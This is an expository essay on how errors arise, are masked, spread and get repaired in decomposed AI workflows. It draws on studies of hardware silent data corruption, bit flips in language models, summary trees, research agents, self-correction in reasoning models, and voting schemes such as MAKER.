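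*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook in which files went missing from a database. Before decompressing a file, the software calculated its size and checked that the size was greater than zero. On one machine, the calculation sometimes gave zero for files that weren't empty, so the software skipped them. The machine's logs showed nothing wrong. The engineers traced the problem to core 59 of one processor, which always gave 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1^53, but correctly gave 142 for 1.1^52.

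Zero was one of the few wrong file sizes that could do damage at that step, because a size of 100 or 200 would have passed the check just as well as 156.

Facebook found hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. Meta (2025), in an article on the reliability of its AI hardware, reports a similar rate for silent data corruption, about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for soft errors. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025) also gives a rate of about one processor in a thousand, but notes that there is no public data on how often programs produce corrupted results. The one-in-a-thousand figure is the share of chips that are defective, not an error rate per calculation, so it can't be used as an ε.

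Defective chips vary widely in how often they make errors. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) that ByteDance had used to train language models. When they reran the work that had exposed the fault, some GPUs went wrong every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million runs. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices, partly because many faults appeared only with particular operations and input values. More careful testing of new hardware would also have missed some faults, since about 40% emerged around a year after installation.

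Masking makes these defects harder to find. One GPU's errors were smaller than 0.001, and Zheng and colleagues warn that later operations can absorb errors of this size. This protects the result but leaves a defective device in service, where it may do more damage on another task.

Checking individual steps can catch hardware faults that checks of the final output miss. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) modified programs to repeat individual instructions and compare the results. They ran these programs on more than 3,000 Google servers already suspected or known to be defective, and detected errors on 100. Their checks found 39% more defective servers than the programs' own checks of the final output. The method works because a defective chip often produces different results for the same instruction and inputs, depending on what else the chip has been doing. It would miss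 an error that is the same every time.

### Flipping bits inside a language model

Language models run on this hardware, so researchers can flip a bit during a model's calculations and see whether the answer changes. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, did this with three small and now dated models, Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B, on 13 sets of questions covering reasoning, languages, maths and programming. They ran ten trials per question, each with one bit flipped at a random place in the model. The models chose the highest-scoring token at each step, so that without a fault the same question would always produce the same answer.

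The researchers compared two types of fault. A computation fault changes one intermediate result once. A memory fault changes one of the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, and the wrong weight stays in place for the rest of the answer. The researchers also varied whether the fault occurred while the model processed the question, while it produced its first token, or at a random later token.

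These are the average accuracies of the three models on four of the tasks:

| Task | No fault | Computation fault, first token | Memory fault, first token | Computation fault, later token | Memory fault, later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science, multiple choice) | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 83.7% | 79.5% | 83.1% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 61.2% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 60.2% |
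| HumanEval (programming) | 42.4% | 38.5% | 37.4% | 42.0% | 41.9% |

Most faults did no harm. The worst case for BoolQ was a computation fault at the first token, which reduced the number of correct answers by about a twentieth. For HumanEval, a memory fault at the first token reduced it by about an eighth. These are net reductions, and some faults may have turned wrong answers into right ones, especially on yes-or-no questions, so the share of fatal faults could be higher.

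Later faults hardly affected the multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions because the first token already contained the answer. The tokens after it were like a result that a program computes but never uses. Some later faults in the programming task may also have been harmless because they fell after the end of a short answer.

Accuracy depended heavily on which bit was flipped. The models stored numbers in a 16-bit format in which some bits set the scale, and flipping the most significant of these can make a number enormous. For Phi on BoolQ, accuracy was 84% without a fault and 63% with this bit flipped. Flips at other positions gave between 80% and 93%. Since some of these results are better than the one without a fault, the measurements must be noisy or come from a different sample of questions.

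When Huang and colleagues put computation faults in single layers of Phi at the first token, its accuracy on ARC fell from 85% to between 81% and 82% for faults in the first 29 layers, and to just over 80% for faults in the last three. They conclude that the models' layers have a natural ability to correct themselves, because faults in the early and middle layers did less damage than faults in the last few. But the difference was small, and most of the loss in accuracy occurred whichever layer had the fault.

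Unused parts of a model also mask faults. Phi has a larger version that uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. Memory faults that occurred while the model was reading the question lowered this version's ARC score by 0.7 percentage points and the ordinary version's by 1.4. But an error in the component that chooses the experts can do serious damage, even though that component is tiny.

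All these figures come from single flips, which may make the models look more robust than they are. Two flips in the same weight reduced Phi's average accuracy over the 13 tasks by 3.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for one flip. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated faults in the logic gates of a GPU, found that only a minority of the bit-flip corruptions were single-bit flips.

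### Why a fault can end at the current token

To write a token, a model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and, in this experiment, picks the one with the highest score. If "yes" scores 5 and "no" scores 3, a fault that raises "no" to 4 does not change the text. The model continues from the same "yes", and the wrong score is discarded. Huang and colleagues use this to explain why computation faults did less damage than memory faults when a model had to write a long answer. A memory fault that corrupts a weight can distort the scores again at every later token.

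This explanation is incomplete, because a model carries forward both the text and a cache of intermediate results for each token it has read or written. A fault can leave wrong values in the cache even if the chosen token is the same. When the researchers flipped bits directly in the cache, average accuracy on ARC fell by only 0.2 to 0.8 points, though it fell much further for some layers. So a fault that leaves the token unchanged has no further effect only if the cache is also intact or nothing later depends on the damaged part. Deployed models also often choose tokens partly at random, so a small change in the scores can sometimes change the token even if the highest-scoring one is the same.

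Some tokens are more sensitive to faults than others. For one maths problem, the researchers tested every fourth token with 100 faults each. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most of these tokens but fell by up to 10 percentage points at two, where about nine in ten faults were still harmless. These figures come from only one problem, but the researchers saw the same pattern in others, which fits the idea that a minority of tokens matter much more than the rest.

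### Random flips and plausible mistakes

A decomposition tree can get similar protection by limiting what its nodes pass on. If the hotel A node counts 40 free rooms instead of 45 but passes on only "yes", the mistake ends there. If it also passes on the count, another node may use the wrong number, much as a later token can use a damaged entry in the cache. But short answers also hide mistakes that a reader could have spotted. An error in shared instructions is the equivalent of a memory fault. If the instructions to every node give the wrong date for the conference, the mistake can affect every lookup that depends on the date, and fixing one answer doesn't fix the others.

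Using the 2003 AVFs of 9% and 28% to estimate the transmission probability t would be a mistake. Those AVFs are so low largely because a particle can strike any bit, including the many that are idle or belong to padding. A sensible tree contains few questions whose answers nobody needs.

Random faults are also more likely than human errors to produce absurd values. A flip in a high bit could turn €12,000 for food into more than €1 billion, which anyone would notice. A person who misreads the caterer's quote might write €25,000. According to Meta, a fault in AI training that produces an invalid number can spread until the whole cluster stops, while a wrong number of ordinary size can go unnoticed for weeks or months.

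Repeating the work is also more effective against random faults. Huang and colleagues had a model produce its first token twice and compared the results. This caught 82% of the harmful computation faults, because a second flip in the same place is very unlikely. Core 59 would have passed this test because it would have given 0 both times. Comparing its result with the 156 from a healthy core would have exposed the fault.

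Comparing two copies of an AI model is less reliable, because they often make the same mistakes. The closest hardware equivalent is a design bug, which, as Vavelidou and colleagues note, affects most or all of the chips in a batch. Two such chips can give the same wrong answer, and replacing one with another from the same batch doesn't help.

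## Errors that make an answer worse without making it wrong

An estimate of what the conference will cost can be slightly wrong and still useful, so it would be too strict to count any wrong output as a failure, as hardware engineers do. The quality of a summary, a research report or a grade also comes in degrees, and many of the errors in them are degrading errors.

The simplest model for such answers adds up the damage. Let εᵢ be the error rate of node i, mᵢ the size of a typical error there, and wᵢ a weight for how much quality the root answer loses per unit of error. Then

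expected loss = sum over all nodes of εᵢ · wᵢ · mᵢ.

Suppose a report has 100 nodes, each node errs 5% of the time, and each error takes one point off a score of 100. The average score is 95, although only 0.6% of reports contain no errors. Doubling the error rate lowers the average to 90. Doubling the number of nodes leaves the average unchanged if each error then takes off only half a point.

Errors don't have to be independent for this formula to hold, but their losses do have to add up. The formula overstates the loss if errors cancel, and understates it if two harmless errors do serious damage together, as with hotels A and B. (If the only loss is a wrong root answer, which costs 1, then wᵢ · mᵢ is the chance that an error at node i is fatal. With equal error rates, the sum is ε times the effective node count.)

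Translation assessors already use an additive model. In the scheme *XToM* (2025) describes, an assessor multiplies the number of errors of each kind by weights for type and severity, adds the results and divides the total by the number of words. *LQM* (2026) gives a minor error a weight of 1, a major error 5 and a critical error 25. Three minor errors and one major error in a 200-word translation add up to 8, or 4% of the word count, so the score is 96 out of 100.

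### Pass marks

*XToM* sets a pass mark of 95. One more major error would lower the score in the example to 93.5, and the translation would fail. A pass mark brings back the cliff of the all-or-nothing model, much as a cost limit does for a yes-or-no question. For the 100-node report, with independent errors, the figures are:

| Error rate per node | Average score | Chance of scoring at least 95 | Chance of no errors |
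|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 98% | 13% |
| 5% | 95 | 62% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 90 | 6% | 0.003% |

Between the first row and the last, the average score falls by 8 points, but the chance of passing falls from near certainty to about one in seventeen.

Unlike in the all-or-nothing case, the sharp drop in the pass rate stays near a 5% error rate as the tree grows, provided that each error matters proportionately less. With 100 nodes, the report passes 79% of the time at a 4% error rate and 44% at 6%. With 1,000 nodes and a tenth of a point per error, it passes about 95% of the time at 4% and 10% at 6%. The drop is steeper for the larger tree, but an error rate safely below 5% is still good enough.

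### Multiplied and added estimates

Some trees estimate a number by multiplying. To estimate how many piano tuners work in a city, one could multiply the number of households by the share that own a piano, the tunings per piano per year, and the hours per tuning, then divide by the hours a tuner works in a year. Suppose each of these five figures is uncertain by a factor of 2, meaning the true value lies between half and twice the estimate about two thirds of the time.

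Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so the errors add up on a logarithmic scale. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and their combined spread grows with the square root of the number of factors. The result is then uncertain by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. If all five errors push the result in the same direction, it is out by 2⁵, or 32. In between, if each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the factor for n figures is

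2^√(n + n(n−1)ρ).

Even a correlation of 0.25 raises the uncertainty from a factor of 4.7 to about 9. Small shared biases also build up. If every figure is off by a factor of 1.2 in the direction that raises the result, the answer is 2.5 times too high. A tree that uses the same model at every node could easily have such a bias.

In a product, doubling any factor doubles the result, so no factor is too small to matter. In a sum, a given percentage error matters in proportion to the size of its term. Doubling the €2,000 for transport raises the cost of the conference by 5%, while doubling the €18,000 for hotel rooms raises it by 45%. Adding also reduces relative uncertainty. If each of the four cost figures is independently uncertain by 20%, the total is uncertain by about 12%, whereas the product of five such figures would be uncertain by about 50%.

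Subtraction is riskier. If the organisers collect €42,000 in fees and estimate the cost at €40,000, a 5% error in the cost is enough to wipe out the expected €2,000 surplus.

### Summaries of summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a large tree for summarising books, for which OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 that are now obsolete. Software cut each book into about 200 pieces of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarised each piece, then merged the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, which left about 20, and kept merging until one remained, usually after three rounds. At each node, the model also received summaries of earlier parts of the book.

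People who had read the books rated the final summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people. They also scored lower than the summaries at any single step. The additive model predicts this, because raters compared each intermediate summary only with its direct input, so those ratings measured a node's own errors, while the rating of the final summary included errors from every level.

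Some errors began at the bottom of the tree, where the model was given too little of the book. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote "her hand in marriage". Other errors came from poor choices about what to keep, as when one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency. Wu and colleagues also worried that summaries could miss themes that a novel builds from small hints, such as growing resentment, because each hint is too minor for a chapter summary.

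The tree reduced about 120,000 tokens to at most 384, so most errors in the bottom summaries must have disappeared, together with most of the facts. Another model answered questions about the books better with the longer summaries one level below the top than with the final summary.

Merging can also introduce errors, and one remedy is to show the merging node some of the original text. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested this on court documents and novels with Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. They checked the claims in summaries of one novel by hand and found that 59.1% were correct with ordinary merging, compared with 72.7% when extracts from the book were added to the summaries being merged. These percentages are consistent with 22 claims per summary, in which case the difference would be only three claims.

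Replacing the summaries with extracts lowered the figure to 48.8% and also reduced coverage. Across 194 novels, the larger model averaged 42.2 with ordinary merging, 45.6 with added extracts and 23.5 with extracts alone on a score that compares a summary's facts with those in an expert's summary. The extracts often contained casual dialogue and scenery, which left less room for the plot.

The shape of the tree matters more here than when every node is necessary. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) points out that each merge risks inventing or losing information, and recommends merging in a tree rather than one text at a time. Both methods need 63 merges to combine 64 texts. But if each merge has a 2% chance of losing a given fact, a fact in the first text has a 28% chance of surviving one-at-a-time merging, where it goes through all 63 merges, and an 89% chance in a balanced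 binary tree, where it goes through six.

### Long research reports

AI systems that search the web and write reports have a similar structure. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three of them. In one, Nvidia's AI-Q, searchers summarise web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator writes the report. A separate model compared sampled sentences from each agent with the material the agent had received. A sentence counted as an error if that material didn't support it or if its citations were missing or incomplete. Many of the errors were therefore not false statements.

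| Agent in AI-Q | Sampled sentences with an error | Share of errors in final reports that began there |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The researchers made errors more than twice as often as the orchestrator but caused far fewer of the errors in the final reports. The orchestrator doesn't use everything in their notes, whereas its own errors go straight into the report. The orchestrator has a much higher weight in the additive model.

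The method may exaggerate the difference, because it starts from the final report and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator leaves out its citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's error. Some invented claims did pass all the way up the tree. In one case, a searcher made up a claim, and the researcher and the orchestrator both repeated it unchanged.

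Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025), in *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, warn of the same problem in a tool that helps journalists search documents. Small models write reports on separate lines of inquiry and then merge them, and no step corrects earlier mistakes. They say that errors pass unchanged into the final report, but they didn't count how many survived, because they checked the final reports only for new errors. They found some, including two severe fabrications that the most reliable of the three models added while merging reports on Donald Trump's Scottish golf course.

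### Omissions and inventions

An omitted fact is harder for the node above to catch than an invented one. If a summary wrongly says that the conference hall has a lift, the node above has a claim to check, and may repeat it, drop it or query it. If the summary leaves out that the hall has no lift, the text still looks complete, and the node above can't restore the fact unless another summary contains it or the node goes back to the source.

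Some omissions at the bottom don't affect the root answer. Suppose a statement in a bottom summary has to pass through three merges, each of which keeps it half the time. Whether true or invented, it has a one in eight chance of reaching the root, so leaving out a true statement affects the root answer in only one run in eight. But a good summariser nearly always keeps an important fact, so omitting one at the bottom nearly always makes the root answer worse.

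Models are bad at spotting omissions even when they have the source. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave AI judges transcripts of medical consultations with notes that were either complete or contained one planted error. Across eight judge designs, the judges scored the flawed note below the complete one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error added or altered content. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

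Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission leaves the judge no text to point at. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of their two methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. A node in a summary tree is usually less able to detect omissions than these judges, because it has no transcript.

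*AbsenceBench* (2025) reports that models detect missing text less reliably when less of it is missing, and much more reliably when a placeholder marks the gap. Nodes could therefore mark deliberate omissions in their answers, but this wouldn't help with facts they missed.

Omissions can also be the more dangerous kind of error. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice on cases that doctors had referred to specialists. Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions of something the model should have recommended. The study tested single answers rather than trees, but a tree that passes such advice upwards would have the same gaps.

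### What an average score hides

Many quality scores are averages. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, scores them partly on the proportion of their checkable claims that are factual. On such a score, a conference briefing with 100 checkable claims gets 99% whether its one false claim is about the colour of the chairs or about wheelchair access. For an organiser whose main speaker uses a wheelchair, the error about access could be fatal to the decision.

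Severity weights help, but dividing the penalty by the text's length weakens their effect in long texts. With the weights in *LQM*, one critical error lowers a 200-word text's score to 87.5 but a 1,000-word text's only to 97.5, which is above the pass mark of 95. Assessors also have to decide which errors are critical without knowing who will read the text. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a study of machine translation, dropped the "critical" category because its definition often depends on context.

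*DeepFact* (2026) gives an example from a research report. A sentence in the report lists several sets of test questions as requiring the reader to combine multiple facts, but most questions in one of the sets, Natural Questions, don't. The error wouldn't matter to most readers, but a researcher choosing a test from the list might pick the wrong one.

Averages over many runs can also hide rare, large errors. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) had models edit a document and then undo the edit, ten times in a row, so that perfect work would restore the original. The best models of early 2026 lost about a quarter of the content on average. About 80% of the loss came from rare round trips that each lowered the score by at least 10 points, even though the average declined smoothly. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, finished with an average score of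 81%, but 62% of its runs never had such a drop.

This was a chain of edits rather than a tree, but systems of any kind can have the same average score and very different risks. A system that always scores 95 has the same expected loss as one that scores 100 in 95% of runs and zero in the rest. Spot checks may not tell them apart if the failures are rare. If one report in a hundred contains an error that would be fatal to the reader's decision, someone who checks 50 reports has a 61% chance of finding no such error.

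When the decision is known in advance, it is better to measure errors against it. The organiser with the wheelchair user can check how often reports get the hall's access wrong or leave it out, and apply the but-for test to those errors.

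## How later steps catch and repair errors

A later step can't easily detect that a summary left out a fact, but it may well detect an implausible figure, such as a catering bill of €417 a head. If it corrects the figure, the error does no harm. The all-or-nothing model excludes such repairs, and allowing them changes how reliability depends on length.

Consider a chain of steps in which each builds on the one before. The chain is on track if finishing it without further mistakes would give the right answer, and off track otherwise. At each step, a chain that is on track leaves it with probability ε, and a chain that is off track returns with probability r, the repair rate. In the long run, departures and returns must balance. If s is the share of time on track, then sε = (1−s)r, which gives

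s = r/(ε + r).

With a 1% error rate and a 30% repair rate, s is 97%. This is also the chance that a long chain is on track at its last step and so gives the right answer. An error lasts only 1/r steps on average, or about 3.3, so only recent errors matter and the chance doesn't depend on how long the chain is.

Trees leave less room for repair, because only the nodes above an error can fix it and nothing can fix an error at the root. If each node above repairs an error with probability r, the error gets past each one with probability 1−r. Repair then works like masking, and the formula for the effective node count applies with t = 1−r. The count never exceeds 1/r in a chain, but in a binary tree it stays bounded only if r is above 50%, because the number of nodes doubles with each level. For the 127-node tree, the effective count is 24 at a repair rate of 30% and 4 at 60%.

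The conference tree is so shallow that an error about the hall can be repaired only at the root. If every combining node repaired 30% of the errors that reached it, the tree's success rate would rise from 78% to about 84%.

### Errors that nobody can undo

Now suppose that a share u of errors is irreversible. Repair still deals with the rest, but each step taken on track has a chance εu of ruining the chain for good. The chance of avoiding this over n steps is roughly (1−εu)^n, so success falls exponentially again, only more slowly. With a 1% error rate and a 30% repair rate, the chance of a right answer is:

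| Steps | No repair | All errors repairable | One error in ten irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 97% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 97% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 97% | 37% |

Over 1,000 steps, the 10% of errors that are irreversible cause nearly all the failures. Raising the repair rate from 30% to 100% would barely improve the success rate, whereas halving u would raise it to about 59%.

### How often agents repair their own errors

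In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by AI agents that browsed the web, edited documents and used desktop applications. Two language models marked where each error began and whether the agent later fixed it, and three researchers checked every label. In one run, an agent looking for flights clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA". It noticed the problem at the next step and reopened the airline's website three steps later.

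The agents repaired 66 of 201 errors in web tasks (33%) and 659 of 1,202 in computer-use tasks (55%). The median repair took three steps in web tasks and two in computer-use tasks, and the slowest took 48 and 78 steps, respectively.

A single repair rate can't explain these figures. If agents fixed half their errors within three steps and continued at that rate, they would fix about 90% within ten, but two thirds of the web errors remained when the run ended. Agents seem to fix some errors almost at once and others never, which is closer to the model with irreversible errors. If every unrepaired error was irreversible, u would be 67% for web tasks and 45% for computer use. With a 1% error rate, the chance of success would then fall to 50% after roughly 100 steps for web tasks and 150 for computer use, compared with 69 without any repair.

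That estimate is too pessimistic, because some unrepaired errors were harmless. Agents completed 20.6% of tasks when they repaired none of their errors, 18.0% when they repaired some, and 60.0% when they repaired all. This suggests that one remaining error often did as much damage as several. But easy tasks probably lead to both more repairs and more successes, so these figures don't show how much the repairs helped.

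Duan and colleagues also found that after repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. They suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first repair. A simpler explanation is that the types of error an agent has already repaired tend to be easy to repair.

Newer models seem to be better at repairing their own errors. On tasks where all the computer-use models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%. Both are now well behind the best models.

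### Planted errors and natural ones

Repair rates are much higher in experiments where researchers plant the errors. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They cut off each model's own correct working at one of five points, changed it and let the same model continue eight times. Some changes were harmless, such as rewording the text. Others added random characters, a Wikipedia paragraph, a false mathematical fact or a wrong reasoning step. The tests used 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had already solved.

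Most models nearly always recovered. In one test on the logic problems, the researchers planted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. Four of the nine models show the range of results:

| Model | Accuracy after one wrong step | Accuracy after five |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 84.9% |
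| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% |

The ability of the model doing the repair mattered more than which model had written the reasoning. When QwQ-32B took over altered reasoning from the 1.5B model, it got most of its eight attempts right on 97.1% of problems. When the 1.5B model took over from QwQ-32B, it did so on 67.1%, hardly better than the 65.3% with its own reasoning. This is a reason to put stronger models near the root of a tree, where they can repair errors from many nodes below.

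Models often wrote something like "Wait, no" just after a change to their reasoning, and von Recum and colleagues think such doubt helps the models recover. Rewording the earlier reasoning kept its meaning but removed much of the doubt. About 8% of the sentences the models wrote next expressed doubt, compared with 15% in unaltered reasoning, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. A tree whose nodes turn tentative notes into confident summaries could also remove doubt that may help later steps recover from errors.

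These recovery rates probably overstate how well models repair their own mistakes. Another model wrote the wrong steps, which may have made them easier to notice. Everything before those steps was correct, and the tests used only problems that the models could solve.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a large difference between planted and natural errors. They inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models working on school maths problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the reasoning reached a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right. In one example, a model concluded that the answer was $20 and then gave the correct answer, $18. The models explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. Phan and colleagues call reaching a right answer after a wrong conclusion hidden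 self-correction, but it takes further experiments to tell whether the models corrected the error or bypassed the written reasoning.

When the models made their own mistakes, hidden corrections were rare. The 8B model made them on 1.9% of all questions, or about 11% of those where its reasoning was wrong. The two larger R1 models made them on 7% and 9% of the questions where their reasoning was wrong, though these figures are based on very few cases. Part of the difference from planted errors arises because natural errors tend to occur on hard questions, while the researchers planted errors in easy ones too.

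Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, reduced this problem by using maths problems that each model solved on some attempts but not others. The four models were small and didn't have the long reasoning phase of the models above. Theron cut short their failed solutions and some of their successful ones, then let the models continue. If a solution contained an error, the cut came just after the first one. From these wrong steps, the models reached the right answer in only 3.0% to 21.4% of continuations, depending on the model. They rarely seemed to notice their errors. When Theron asked them after each step how confident they were that everything so far was right, their confidence averaged 95.1% to 99.9% at the step where they first went wrong.

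Training a model to repair planted errors doesn't necessarily teach it to repair its own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the worked examples contained planted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. On Sudoku, one of the models recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of the natural errors made by a version of the same model trained on correct examples.

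For multiplication, the program that generated the planted errors could reproduce at least 95% of the natural errors exactly, but it chose errors at random, whereas a model's errors depend on the situation. The best model at multiplication recognised 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the original mistake. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is why reinforcement learning, in which models practise on their own attempts, has worked better for teaching self-correction.

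### False alarms

A check can also turn a right subanswer into a wrong one. If this happens with probability f at each step, a chain on track leaves it with probability of about ε + f, so the long-run share on track becomes

r/(ε + f + r).

With a 1% error rate and a 30% repair rate, a 1% false-alarm rate lowers the share of correct results from 97% to 94%, and a 5% rate lowers it to 83%. A ten-step chain with no checks would be right 90% of the time, so checks with a 5% false-alarm rate would make it less accurate. Such checks would help only in chains longer than about 18 steps.

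Theron measured this trade-off by replacing the confidence a model stated after a step and telling the model to re-examine its work if that confidence was below 50%. For Llama-3.1-8B, inserting 10% instead of 95% raised the share of wrong solutions the model repaired from 16.6% to 32.5%. After correct steps, the same change lowered its success rate by 22.8 percentage points, to 53.4%.

Casting doubt therefore helps only if enough of the doubted steps are wrong. If a share π of them is wrong, this model gains 15.9π points and loses 22.8(1−π) points, which balance at π = 59%. The threshold was 28% for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely abandoned correct work, and 81% for Mistral-7B, which repaired few errors.

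A checker can easily fall below these levels when errors are rare. Suppose 1% of steps are wrong, and a checker flags 80% of the wrong steps and 5% of the right ones. Then only 14% of its flags point to real errors. It helps if a flag leads someone to gather new evidence instead of just doubting the step. Someone who rings the caterer about a correct price will normally hear the same price again and leave it unchanged.

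### Errors that lead to more errors

The two-state model treats a chain that has returned to the track like one that never left it, but many language models do worse once their earlier answers contain mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. In their running-total task, they replaced a chosen share of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Inherited errors couldn't explain the drop, because a turn counted as right if the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

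Even models with more than 200 billion parameters got worse when their record contained errors, though they were nearly perfect at turn 100 when it was correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

Telling models to check their answers helped only partly, but removing earlier turns from the context reduced the effect. The reasoning models that were unaffected didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why.

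Suppose that, through self-conditioning, a first error raises the later error rate from 1% to 3%, even after the error is repaired. A long chain will almost certainly contain an error, so its long-run share of steps on track falls from 97% to 91%. If the repair rate also drops from 30% to 10%, the share falls to 77%. Replacing a wrong answer in the record should therefore work better than leaving it and adding a correction underneath.

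Isolated workspaces protect a tree's nodes from most of each other's mistakes, but they can also make repair harder. For example, a cost node that receives only "food: €25,000" has no price quote to compare it with. Giving the node a way to look up the quote would let it check the figure without reading through other nodes' mistakes.

### Actions that change the world

A wrong figure in a spreadsheet is easy to replace, but a payment to the wrong hotel may be impossible to recover. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied this difference in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. It separated actions that change something, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund, from actions that only gather information. For each run, it compared the number of actions of each type with the number in a successful run of the same task. It then estimated, for three models, how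 each additional action of difference affected the odds of success.

Each extra difference in the number of environment-changing actions cut the odds of success by 87% to 96% in the airline tasks and by 55% to 92% in the shop tasks. For information-gathering actions, the reduction was 1% to 19%. The largest effects for both types of action were for Claude Sonnet 4 in the airline tasks. If it would otherwise succeed 80% of the time, one difference in environment-changing actions would lower its success rate to 14%, while one in information-gathering actions would lower it to 76%.

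These figures show which actions matter most, but they don't measure whether an error can be undone. If an agent never issues a required refund, it has taken one action too few and the task fails, but someone could still send the money. The method also misses a refund of the wrong amount, because the number of actions is still correct.

Still, it makes sense to check these actions before they happen. They make up only 14% to 18% of all steps, so SABER, the safeguard that Cuadron and colleagues built, asks the user to confirm each one. It also reminds the model of the rules and removes outdated material from its context. Together, the three measures raised one model's success on the shop tasks by about 11%, though a simulated user gave the confirmations.

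In the model with irreversible errors, a check that prevents a share c of them cuts the rate of exponential decline in success from εu to εu(1−c). With a 1% error rate and one error in ten irreversible, preventing 90% of the irreversible errors would raise the success rate over 1,000 steps from 37% to about 88%. Later repair can't do this, however good it is. The conference organisers can correct almost anything in their tree until they act on the answer and pay a deposit, so the final check should come just before they pay.

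### Asking the same question repeatedly

Another way to repair an error is to ask for the same step several times and drop the answers that lose a vote. Meyerson and colleagues used this method, in a system called MAKER, for their million-move Towers of Hanoi puzzle. At each step, the system does the following:

1. It gives a model the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asks for the next move and the position that results.
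2. It discards the response if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.
3. It counts a valid response as a vote for that move and position.
4. It stops when one answer is k votes ahead of every other answer, and passes the winning position to the next step.

If each response is right with probability p and all the wrong responses agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

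p^k/(p^k + (1−p)^k).

With p at 99%, requiring a lead of three votes gives about one wrong step in a million, compared with one in about 3,400 for a simple majority of three. The lead rule is more reliable because it adds votes whenever responses disagree, yet it needs only slightly more than three responses per step on average. A lead of three still gives only a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves, but a lead of four raises that to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it stays small even for very long tasks.

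Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model with a lower error rate than the one in this example, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. Every move was correct. Most steps took three rounds of voting, though one took 18.

The task made errors much easier to correct than they would be in most decompositions. Every prompt contained a working strategy, so the model never had to plan. Each step was tiny, its inputs were complete, and software could tell whether two answers were identical. The researchers could also measure the error rate in advance because they knew every correct move. Voting would not have fixed a bad strategy, since the responses would have agreed on the wrong moves. In preliminary tests, a version that also split up the task itself gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, but that is very different from answering a question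 such as whether an AI system is safe.

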